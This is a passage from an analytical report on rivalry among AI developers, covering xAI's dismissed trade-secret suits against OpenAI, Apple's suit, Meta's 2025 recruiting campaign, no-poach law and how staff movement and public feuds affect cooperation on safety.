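The complaint also accused OpenAI of unfair competition under California law. In her notice before the February hearing, Lin took the view that the state's trade-secret law replaces other civil claims based on the same alleged theft. xAI argued that the poaching had separately harmed competition, but it had described the poaching only as a means of getting secrets and had given no other reason why hiring these people was anticompetitive. A developer that merely loses much of a team to a rival therefore gets little help from this area of law.

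Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend the complaint. xAI instead asked her to pause the case for six months so it could look for evidence through other litigation. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Lin refused in March, on the grounds that a company has to investigate its claims before it sues.

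### The interview presentation and the final dismissal

xAI's new complaint dropped the unfair competition claim and concentrated on Li's job interviews. Li had been responsible for Grok 4's post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of data. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in these areas and had picked Li for that reason. OpenAI asked him to present a past project, and its engineers in the same field listened. xAI argued that asking Li for such a presentation was as good as asking for its secrets.

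Lin rejected this in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 15 June 2026. Employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and xAI offered no facts showing that Li could not discuss his without revealing secrets. If asking such a question were enough for liability, almost any technical interview with a competitor's employee would be risky.

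xAI's other argument was that OpenAI's interviewers must have realised what they were hearing and should have stopped considering Li. It described his slides in some detail. They allegedly covered training recipes, the results of different methods and problems that xAI had found in its models, and an xAI engineer had confirmed that they contained several secrets. But xAI did not file the slides with its complaint or allege that Li had actually displayed them. Lin could not tell how much detail either the slides or the talk had contained. She also noted that an xAI engineer could recognise an xAI secret where an OpenAI engineer might not.

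The first slide was marked "confidential". Lin wrote that to infer anything from the label, she would have to assume that Li had shown the slide or read the label aloud. She would also have to assume that the interviewers thought the label referred to xAI's information, and not to Li's agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private, and that they understood the information was a trade secret and not merely sensitive.

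She found an obvious innocent explanation at each step. The explanation involving the recruitment agreement seems the least convincing, because a label on slides about Grok more naturally refers to xAI's information. But xAI's case depended on all three assumptions, and it had no facts to rule out the innocent explanations.

Lin compared this with an earlier case in which the biotechnology company Genentech sued a competitor. The competitor had allegedly received a report with Genentech's name on it, marked confidential and internal, along with an instruction not to show it to anyone. xAI alleged nothing as explicit. Li's refusal to testify didn't help xAI's case either, because even if it implied that he had shared secrets, it didn't show whether OpenAI knew.

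Lin also found that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known. Li's talk could at most have caused OpenAI to acquire a secret, and Lin read "acquisition" as requiring some active effort, not just passively receiving one. She refused to let xAI amend the complaint again because it had already had several chances. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) described the dismissal as "with prejudice", while Lin's own words were "without leave to amend". Either way, xAI could continue only by appealing.

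In July, MLex reported that xAI had filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Lin's reading of "acquisition" looks more open to challenge than the rest of her ruling, because in 2010 the Ninth Circuit relied on a dictionary definition of the word that included simply coming into possession of something. Lin distinguished that case, which concerned Idaho law, reasoning that the definition did not address passive receipt. Winning this point would not be enough for xAI. It would also have to persuade the appeals judges either that OpenAI's interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing secrets, or that the request for a presentation was encouragement to steal.

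Lin was deciding whether xAI had described enough facts to justify a trial. She did not examine OpenAI's systems, so none of this establishes that OpenAI never used xAI's code. Tishler explains why outsiders have trouble detecting such use. If a manufacturer adopts a competitor's process, the product may reveal it, but stolen code or a borrowed training method leaves few traces in a finished model. A plaintiff might notice an unexpected jump in capability or a patent application that reflects its own work. Otherwise it needs the rival's internal documents, which it usually gets only after the judge has let the case proceed. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that the court did not address how xAI could prove use.

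OpenAI could have won this dismissal whether or not it had secretly benefited from xAI's work, so the ruling gives other developers very little reason to trust OpenAI more or less. The conduct of the suit is slightly better evidence about xAI. xAI accused OpenAI of organising a theft, then asked for six months to find facts that would connect OpenAI to one.

### The antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI

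In August 2025, shortly before the trade-secret cases, xAI and X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They accused the two companies of conspiring to thwart competition in emerging AI markets and sought billions of dollars. Antitrust law doesn't forbid companies to work together, so the plaintiffs have to show an agreement, or conduct by a dominant company, that unlawfully harms competition.

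Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case on 13 November 2025, which meant Apple and OpenAI had to answer the allegations. He gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025), so the ruling offers little help in judging how strong the allegations are. By early 2026 the parties were fighting over evidence. In a filing on 2 February, OpenAI (2026) accused X and xAI of destroying messages and asked the court for a remedy. This is an opponent's allegation, and it is separate from whether Apple and OpenAI broke the law.

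xAI complained that an OpenAI recruiter used an encrypted app, and OpenAI complained that xAI's messages no longer exist. Neither accusation proves bad faith, but the habits they describe, if real, would make an agreement to slow down harder to verify, because internal messages are among the best records of whether a company is keeping such an agreement.

The suit also gives other developers a reason to be cautious about agreements that exclude xAI. A company willing to challenge a rival's partnership under antitrust law might also challenge a safety agreement, particularly one that limited competition, even if it believed the participants were sincere about safety. A competitor could be a stronger plaintiff than the consumers who sued over the pacing statements of September 2026, because it would know the industry better and could afford a longer case.

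### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple, which is not a frontier AI developer as defined here, sued OpenAI less than a year after xAI had sued the two of them together. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reported the suit in July 2026. Apple alleges that OpenAI obtained Apple's trade secrets through people it hired. The two companies had been partners through an agreement announced in 2024 involving Apple's voice assistant, Siri, and became competitors in hardware after OpenAI bought Jony Ive's company io Products for $6.4 billion.

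The Next Web observed that this case and xAI's raise almost identical questions, and concluded that OpenAI would now have to argue the other side. That conclusion seems wrong for Apple's original claim, because OpenAI was again the company doing the hiring and still benefited from a rule that requires evidence of the hiring company's own conduct. Lin's ruling could help OpenAI, although a different judge would not have to follow it.

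On 14 October 2026, OpenAI made an accusation of its own, telling the court that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple. Berg (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*, reports that OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. OpenAI was being sued, so it had an obvious interest in making the dispute look mutual.

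On its face, OpenAI's accusation is stronger than xAI's complaint in one respect. OpenAI says the information reached Apple, whereas xAI could not say what OpenAI's interviewers had heard or seen. Under Lin's reading of the law, OpenAI would still have to show that Apple knew or should have known that the files contained secrets, and that Apple had sought or used them. Apple could also use the argument with which OpenAI persuaded Lin, that a company is not responsible for everything a new employee brings along.

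Apple's dispute arose from hiring and hardware, between companies that were not racing each other to build AGI, yet its accusations closely resemble xAI's. Such suits can evidently arise without fears about an AI race or a personal grudge like the one between Musk and Altman. The case provides little evidence about whether frontier developers can cooperate on safety.

### What the suits found and what they cost

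| Plaintiff | Defendant | Claim | Outcome | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Xuechen Li | Trade secrets, breach of contract, computer access, fraud | Restraining order on 2 September 2025; OpenAI withdrew his job offer | 28 August 2025 |
| X and xAI | Apple and OpenAI | Antitrust | Judge refused to dismiss on 13 November 2025; dispute over evidence in February 2026 | August 2025 |
| xAI | OpenAI | Trade secrets; at first also unfair competition | Dismissed on 24 February 2026 and, without leave to amend, on 15 June; xAI appealed in July | 24 September 2025 |
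| Apple | OpenAI | Trade secrets | OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple on 14 October 2026 | July 2026 |

No ruling in the table finds that a company stole a trade secret. The allegations that Li and Fraiture took source code are serious, and Lin thought xAI might be able to sue a couple of its former employees. But xAI could not support the further claim that a rival company wanted the files, which is the claim that matters for trust between developers.

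The money involved was also small for companies of this size. In July 2026 OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reports. The Act allows such an award to a defendant who wins against a bad-faith claim. By comparison, OpenAI had paid $6.4 billion for io. A case that goes to trial costs far more, as Comet's fees show, but xAI's never reached trial. Managers' time and the risk of exposing internal documents are harder to measure, but two large companies can probably keep up this kind of litigation for years.

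Individuals are much more exposed. Li lost a job offer and had to defend himself while facing a possible criminal case. xAI named Pothanis and Dalton in a complaint about an alleged scheme to steal secrets but described no specific wrongdoing by either. An engineer who saw what happened to Li might reasonably decide never to copy a file before resigning, which is what the law is supposed to achieve. The treatment of the other two could instead discourage people from changing jobs at all, or at least from following colleagues to the same competitor.

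All eight departures came before xAI sued anyone, so they are not evidence of how its suits affected later decisions. A large pay offer could easily outweigh a small chance of legal trouble, especially if the new employer promises to pay for a lawyer. The clearest effect of the suits was to impose costs, which fell most heavily on a few people with far less money than either company.

### Talking to a rival's engineers about safety

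Someone who warns a counterpart at another company about a dangerous behaviour in a model may have to explain how the behaviour arose. The slides at issue in xAI's case allegedly covered what caused problems in post-training, how xAI trained its model's behaviour, and problems it had identified along the way. Safety researchers at different companies would want to discuss these same subjects. If a developer regards its findings about them as trade secrets, an engineer can't assume that a conversation is harmless just because its purpose is safety.

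Lin's ruling protects a company that hears a trade secret better than the engineer who reveals it. On her reading, a company does not acquire a secret unlawfully merely by hearing it, but an engineer who reveals one without the employer's consent may have disclosed it unlawfully and broken a confidentiality agreement. Acting on the information could still count as unauthorised use if the company knew that it was secret and that the engineer had no right to share it. This is awkward for safety warnings, which are useful only if someone acts on them.

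The Act protects people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. It does not similarly protect people who tell a competitor about a flaw in a model, and most such flaws do not violate any law.

An AI engineer who traded advice as freely as von Hippel's steel engineers did would depend on the employer's goodwill, which is least reliable when the two companies are already in court. Fear of a suit probably makes AI engineers more careful about what they say, particularly to a counterpart who might later recruit them. This is an inference from the legal rules and from what happened to Li, since none of the cases was about a conversation on safety.

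The problem is much easier to solve for official exchanges, because sharing information with the owner's consent is not misappropriation. Developers can agree in writing which test results, attacks and dangerous behaviours their staff may discuss, and promise not to sue over those discussions. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed work it had done with Anthropic and Google. That work took place between the companies themselves, so the participants presumably had permission to talk. An engineer who notices something alarming and wants to phone a former colleague at another developer may not have permission.

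## Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign and the movement of researchers between companies

xAI sued after losing eight employees to OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI lost at least ten researchers to Meta and responded with an angry memo and higher pay. Companies on good terms also hire each other's staff, so Meta's campaign is evidence of hostility only if it went beyond what an ordinary competitor would do.

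### How Meta assembled its team

Meta began the campaign after Llama 4, the language model it released in April 2025, disappointed developers. According to Quartz, researchers largely concluded that Meta had designed the model to look more advanced than it was. In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer.

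Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale as a way to poach Wang and the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab. They are probably right about the motive, but Meta also got almost half of a working business for its money, though some of Meta's rivals soon ended their contracts with Scale.

By July, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had announced a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang published a list of 11 recruits, seven of whom had worked at OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. The Decoder reported that the division's core team, TBD Lab, builds Meta's largest models and works almost entirely apart from the rest of the company.

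Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. He compiled a wish list and visited candidates at home, sometimes with homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. He also invited them to his houses and ran a group chat with other Meta executives called "Recruiting Party".

Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai opened OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024, after OpenAI hired them from Google DeepMind. In 2025 they were among the first to leave OpenAI for Meta. Days later Meta hired four more OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Yu had led OpenAI's Perception team, according to Fortune. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, followed.

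Meta also hired Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team; Anton Bakhtin, who had worked on Claude at Anthropic; Mat Velloso from Google DeepMind; and Daniel Gross, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever after Sutskever left OpenAI (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*, 2026).

### The pay figures and who stated them

The best-known figure for Meta's offers comes from Altman, who said in a June 2025 podcast interview that the company was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Most other figures come from WIRED, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal, which relied largely on unnamed sources.

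| Figure | Who stated it | What it described |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Altman | Signing bonuses offered to OpenAI staff |
| Up to $300 million over four years | WIRED | Packages offered to top researchers, with at least ten such offers going to OpenAI staff |
| More than $200 million over several years | Bloomberg | Pang's package |
| $1.5 billion | The Wall Street Journal | Bonuses in an offer that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, at first turned down |

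Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees in a leaked meeting that Altman's account was "dishonest" and exaggerated. He said that only a small group of leaders had received very large offers, and that these were complex packages rather than simple cash bonuses. Beyer said publicly that he hadn't received a $100 million signing bonus. Zuckerberg said many of the published numbers were inaccurate but accepted that Meta was paying a premium for the best people.

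Altman and Bosworth disagree less than their language suggests. WIRED's sources said that the largest packages paid more than $100 million in the first year, and that some included stock that vested immediately. For a recruit, stock owned from the start is very close to a signing bonus. Altman was probably right about the size of a few offers, and Bosworth was right that most recruits got far less.

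The Decoder (2025) suggested that Altman might have publicised a high number to disrupt Meta's recruiting by pushing it to offer more. A researcher who has heard about $100 million may feel insulted by an offer of $20 million. No outsider can check this explanation, and the quarrel is weak evidence about either man's honesty because the contracts are private.

Altman had also said that Meta's offers were failing to win over his people. After Yu and the others left, *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort* (Nusca and Sternlicht, 2025) called this at least partly incorrect. But Altman made the claim before those departures became public, so it may have been true at the time.

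The $1.5 billion figure needs the most caution. The Wall Street Journal reported it as the size of an offer from Meta that Tulloch rejected. He joined Meta a few months later on terms that are not public, but reports since then often treat the sum as what he earned there.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

After the four departures in late June, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to the whole staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to Quartz. He and Altman were working "around the clock" to talk to people with offers from Meta, and the company was adjusting its pay.

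OpenAI had planned to give its staff a week off to recover. In a passage Chen included in the memo, another OpenAI leader warned that Meta would use the week to press people to decide quickly and alone, and told staff not to accept "ridiculous exploding offers", which expire after a short time. This is the least friendly conduct anyone accused Meta of during the campaign, but the accusation may not be accurate, since it came from managers who were trying to stop their staff from leaving.

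The rest of the memo was less hostile. Chen called the skirmishes with Meta a "side quest" and told staff to focus on turning computing power into intelligence. Some of the anger inside OpenAI was directed at its own management. Cheng Lu, an engineer there, called the four departures a "huge loss" in a post he later deleted, and said he was disappointed that OpenAI's leaders hadn't kept them.

By the start of 2026, OpenAI had given staff more stock, shortened the wait before new employees owned their shares, and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. These bonuses were a small fraction of Meta's largest offers, but OpenAI could pay them to many more people.

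Dario Amodei said in a July 2025 interview that Anthropic would not match Meta's individual offers, because it would be unfair to pay one employee ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had picked that person. The policy later became easier to maintain as Anthropic's stock rose in value. Exame calculated in *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) that $100,000 in stock given to an Anthropic employee in 2023 would have been worth nearly $23 million on paper by August 2026, before dilution and limits on selling. Exame also cites an Axios report that Amodei was now worried about recruits who came for the money and not for the company's mission.

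### What happened to the recruits

Some recruits left within weeks. Ethan Knight moved from TBD Lab to OpenAI, and the Financial Times reported that Zhao had threatened to leave too, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the new division in under two months, according to TipRanks. Most were long-serving Meta employees rather than new recruits, and Meta said some attrition was normal.

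The table follows some of the best-known recruits through 2026.

| Recruit | Joined Meta from | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang | Apple, July 2025 | Left for OpenAI in February 2026 |
| Mat Velloso | Google DeepMind, July 2025 | Announced his departure in early 2026 |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI, June 2025 | Announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to start a company |
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines, autumn 2025 | Leaving in September 2026 |
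| Daniel Gross | Safe Superintelligence, summer 2025 | Still at Meta in November 2026, as vice president of product |

The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI hires ex-Apple models head from Meta* that OpenAI pursued Pang for several months before he left Meta. He had told colleagues that he was happy there. Eight months earlier, Chen had compared similar recruiting by Meta to a burglary.

Money also caused trouble between Meta's new recruits and its existing staff. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for more than a decade, had to report to Wang after the reorganisation. He left at the end of 2025 and publicly criticised Wang's lack of experience in AI research, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026). Bert Maher, a software engineer at Meta for 12 years, went to Anthropic. Recruiter Amy Anton had warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer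 in July 2025 that public contests for expensive recruits can make existing staff feel undervalued.

Meta's campaign still produced models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new division, and Yu's team also produced models that generate images and video, as 凤凰网 reported in *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). Albergotti reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) that Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had launched a family of open-source models and an AI assistant in September. It is unclear why he left.

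Meta also kept attracting people from its rivals. Madhu Gurumurthy, a product leader on Google's Gemini models, joined in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's Gemini Product Chief Madhu Gurumurthy Exits For Meta* (2026). Even so, Meta's spending had bought it a working laboratory without making it one of the leaders. Kan and colleagues wrote that month that frontier AI increasingly felt like a race between OpenAI and Anthropic.

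### Windsurf, Thinking Machines and other ways to get a rival's staff

A company can hire a team without buying its employer. In July 2025 OpenAI's agreement to buy Windsurf, which makes AI tools for programmers, fell through. Google then agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its researchers. NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* loosely describes this sum as an offer to Mohan. Most of Windsurf's employees did not go with him, and Cognition, another start-up, bought the rest of the company.

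Anthropic had already restricted Windsurf's access to Claude when it expected OpenAI to buy the company. Windsurf therefore suffered from competition between three developers, although none of them had a quarrel with it. Google's part looks opportunistic. It hired Mohan only after OpenAI's deal had failed, and it would have had the same commercial reason to hire him even if Google and OpenAI had been on excellent terms.

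Thinking Machines Lab lost far more of its founders. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started the company with several former colleagues, and it raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, its technology chief, returned to OpenAI with Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. By April, according to The Next Web (2026), five members of the founding group had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI.

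Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left in the summer. She said the role was affecting her health. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI.

Murati's company was also recruiting. It replaced Zoph with Soumith Chintala, a prominent engineer from Meta, and by April it had grown to around 130 employees, more than four times its original size. The company kept operating after losing most of its founders, but those founders were much of what its investors had paid for.

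Metz moved again in August 2026, to Meta. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that he had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and had been back at OpenAI for only a few months. Neither OpenAI nor Meta ruled him out for having worked at a rival. OpenAI rehired him after he had helped found a competitor, and Meta hired him from OpenAI, whose chief research officer had compared Meta's recruiting to theft.

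Other companies also recruited from their rivals. Microsoft hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google in 2025. xAI hired over a dozen from Meta, and Musk called Meta's offers "insane".

In June 2026 Google lost two of its most famous researchers in the same week. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold, went to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

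### What retention data can show

Individual cases are weak evidence of how often researchers move, because reporters write about famous researchers. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers mainly through public profiles, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

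These figures predate Meta's campaign, so they can't show its effect on retention. They also leave out people without an up-to-date public profile and do not separate resignations from dismissals. Anthropic's lead of two percentage points over DeepMind is too small to support a claim about which company has the more loyal staff. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is large enough to take more seriously.

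SignalFire also found that engineers were about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. VietTimes' *Vì sao hàng loạt nhân tài công nghệ rời bỏ Google, Meta* repeats this figure without giving the number of moves behind it. If the ratio compares raw counts, it depends partly on the sizes of the companies. For example, if OpenAI had three times as many engineers and 1% of each company's engineers moved to the other every year, three times as many would move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction, even though engineers at both companies were equally likely to switch. Size alone probably doesn't explain a ratio of eight, though.

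VietTimes, citing the research platform alphaXiv, reports that Meta has lost more than 200 well-known researchers. That count is less useful. Meta has run one of the world's largest AI research groups for over a decade, so it's impossible to tell whether 200 is unusual without knowing what period the count covers and how many people Meta employed.

Pay explains only part of this movement. Exame reports that researchers also cited access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to follow their own approach. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found a company with three longtime colleagues. Sources quoted by VietTimes blamed organisational friction rather than salary.

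Some researchers also expect AI systems to take over part of their work and reduce their bargaining power. That gives them a reason to accept a large offer now, regardless of who makes it or what they think of their current employer.

### Why companies can't simply agree to stop

Employers have traditionally ended hiring wars with no-poach agreements, in which they promise not to recruit each other's staff. Silicon Valley's largest companies tried this in the 2000s. In September 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar because pairs of them had promised not to contact each other's employees with job offers. The department argued that the promises were broader than any joint project required and reduced competition for skilled workers. The six companies settled at once and agreed to stop, without paying a fine.

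About 64,000 employees then claimed in a class action that the agreements had held down their pay. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel offered $324.5 million, which Judge Lucy Koh rejected as too low. In 2015 she approved a settlement of $415 million, or about $6,500 per employee before lawyers' fees.

The evidence also showed that Google and Apple avoided recruiting each other's employees partly because they feared retaliation. In 2005 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told colleagues that Steve Jobs of Apple had threatened "war" if Google hired from the team behind Apple's web browser. The companies were partners on fairly good terms at the time. Neither restraint in hiring nor recruiting from another company is therefore a reliable sign of how the companies regard each other.

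Since 1872, California law has also voided almost any agreement that prevents someone from working in a lawful profession, including non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor. A state law that took effect in 2024 extended this protection to clauses signed outside California. Employers can still require confidentiality, which is why disputes over departing staff reach the courts as trade-secret suits.

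OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all headquartered in California. Any of them could decide on its own not to recruit from a rival, but asking the rival to promise the same would carry a serious legal risk. A developer that wanted peaceful relations with its rivals would therefore find it hard to establish them over recruiting.

### Whether a raid shows hostility

The law makes recruiting a poor test of trust because honest and dishonest developers will both do it. Suppose 95% of companies that keep their promises recruit from rivals, and 97% of companies that break them do. Learning that a company recruits from rivals should then lower trust in it only from 0.7 to about 0.696, by the calculation used earlier for feuds.

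Meta's spending also makes sense without any wish to hurt OpenAI. Its profit in 2024 was $62.4 billion. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a person who raised that profit by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. A 0.16% increase in one year would cover that pay. Goldfarb added that nobody yet knew how much AI would change Meta's business, so the recruits might turn out to be overpaid. Even if they did, that wouldn't show that Meta meant to hurt OpenAI.

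Meta's recruiting looks like an attempt to catch up, and the failure of Llama 4 explains its timing. Meta put its recruits to work on its main models, whereas a company that mainly wanted to damage a competitor might have given them little to do. It also recruited from Apple, which was not a leading developer of frontier models, and from start-ups that posed little threat to it.

Hiring patterns also don't match the known quarrels very well. Wang once shared a house with Altman, yet he ran a division that hired many of Altman's researchers. Google lost two of its best-known researchers in June 2026, Shazeer to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic, yet by September it had been working with both companies on safety for several weeks. The departures may have made that work less close, but nobody has reported this.

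Recruiting can still create new hostility. Chen compared it to a burglary, which suggests that he thought of OpenAI's researchers as belonging to the company, and a manager who feels robbed may be slower to believe the next promise from the company responsible. The raid could therefore lower trust even though it was no evidence of whether Meta keeps its word. Meta was not part of the safety work that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, but it had also stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum's launch in 2023, two years before the raid.

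### What movement does to safety work

Movement between companies spreads knowledge about safety and gives researchers friends at other developers. VietTimes reported that by June 2026 more than 15 former OpenAI employees held important positions at Anthropic, seven of them from OpenAI's safety teams. These former employees know how OpenAI tests its models and whom to call there about a problem. The steel engineers von Hippel studied relied on such acquaintances when they asked competitors for help.

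People who have worked at several organisations can also compare them, which gives them a better basis for judging the industry than someone who has spent a whole career at one company. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later led safety work at a US government institute, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. ynet's *מה באמת קורה בתעשיית ה-AI* reports that he warned on joining that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to sufficiently reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

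Being able to leave also gives safety staff some power over their employer. If it breaks its promises, they can move to a competitor that takes safety more seriously. OpenAI introduced faster vesting to keep staff, but it also reduces the money they lose by leaving. Few people will give up a large sum to make an objection. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, did so in September 2026, when he resigned two months before his stock would have vested and accused the industry of weakening its controls to keep up with competitors.

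However, OpenAI loses every safety researcher who leaves for Anthropic, and research programmes need people who have worked together for years and remember what they have already tried. If seven people leave a team one at a time for different employers, their knowledge may spread while the team's unfinished work stops. We can't tell which effect is larger from the available figures, because they count only the people who moved and don't record which projects ended.

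The harm is clearer when a developer hires people whose work served several companies. Outside testers are most useful when rivals can all rely on them, and few companies would give sensitive information to a team that a competitor had just hired. Virtue AI tested AI systems for weaknesses and had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government's standards institute. Meta hired the company's founders and other staff in June 2026 and parted with them about four months later, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. Meta said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and that it remained committed to safety. Meta's hiring from Scale's safety and evaluation lab raises the same concern.

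Frequent departures also encourage secrecy. A developer that expects to lose a tenth of its researchers to competitors within a year has good reason to tell each of them less. The isolation of TBD Lab is consistent with this, although Meta may have just wanted to protect a small team from the company's bureaucracy. Such secrecy would make it harder for employees to notice if their company broke a safety promise.

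Recruits can also bring methods that help a weaker developer catch up. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, this limit falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Meta's results suggest that hiring alone closes a gap slowly, but the leading developers also hire from each other, and the gaps between them are smaller.

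The movement of researchers between companies would make it riskier to cheat on an agreement to slow down AI development. A developer that secretly kept training would have to trust every employee who knew about it, including those who might soon work for a rival. Confidentiality agreements limit what those employees could say, but the risk of a leak would still discourage cheating. Companies also need less trust in each other to agree to slow down if cheating would be detected sooner.

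But a developer that slowed down alone might lose its researchers to one that didn't. Many researchers want a lot of computing power and a chance to work on the most capable models, and a paused company would offer less of both. In the assurance game described earlier, pacing while the other company races had a payoff of 0. If departures lower that payoff to −1, the trust a company needs before it will pace rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

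The companies could reduce this risk by promising not to recruit each other's staff during a slowdown, but that would be a no-poach agreement. US law sometimes allows such a promise when a legitimate joint project reasonably requires it and the restriction is no broader than necessary. No court has decided whether a slowdown for safety would qualify. Without government approval, developers that tried it would risk the kind of class action that cost Apple, Google and the others $415 million.

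## Public attacks by company leaders and rival political spending

Antitrust law stops developers from agreeing not to recruit each other's staff, but their leaders insult each other by choice. They have done so often, in front of customers, investors, recruits and officials who might reward them for it. An attack on a rival's product is almost no evidence of whether the rival keeps its promises, and calling its leader a liar is more relevant. Accusing a rival of faking its concern for safety matters most, because an agreement to slow down would be a promise about safety, and a company that believes the accusation has little reason to sign.

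An accusation may be true or false whether or not the speaker believes it. The speaker's belief matters a great deal for coordination, because a company acts on its own view of a rival.

### The Super Bowl advertisements

Anthropic advertised at the Super Bowl for the first time on 8 February 2026. It spent millions of dollars on satirical commercials headlined "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", all with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The commercials did not name OpenAI, which was planning to sell advertisements inside ChatGPT, but *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) describes them as an obvious jab at the company.

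Altman replied on X before the game that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", and said they misrepresented how OpenAI would use advertising. He added that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who could not pay. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said on television that the campaign wasn't about OpenAI or "any other company other than us". That is hard to believe, because the commercials told viewers that ads were coming to AI, which would make little sense unless another company was introducing them.

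This quarrel was about a business model. If Anthropic broke its promise to keep Claude free of advertisements, its customers would notice within a day, but a developer that broke a promise to pace its AI development could hide it for months. The quarrel is therefore a poor guide to how either company would behave in a slowdown, whoever was right about the commercials.

Anthropic had also advertised its own trustworthiness. In May 2025 it put up billboards in San Francisco that read "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama", which many people took as a reference to Altman's dismissal and return. Because Anthropic was selling trust as a product feature, it had a commercial reason to make a rival look untrustworthy.

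Outsiders made the feud look worse than it was by adding hostility on social media that neither company had produced. Before the game, people on X spread invented headlines about OpenAI's own commercial, including one on a fake copy of a trade magazine's website, and OpenAI executives had to deny them.

### Musk, Altman and the photograph in New Delhi

Musk and Altman have attacked each other more personally. When Musk's group bid for OpenAI's assets in February 2025, Altman declined. Tech.co's *Musk and Altman Agree to Fast Track Their AI Lawsuit* describes his reply as a polite "no thank you", but Altman also offered to buy Musk's company X, using its old name, Twitter, for a tenth of the sum. Musk called him a swindler. The next day, Altman suggested in a television interview that Musk acted out of insecurity. That August, shortly before xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, Altman accused Musk of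 manipulating X to help his own companies, and Musk called him a liar.

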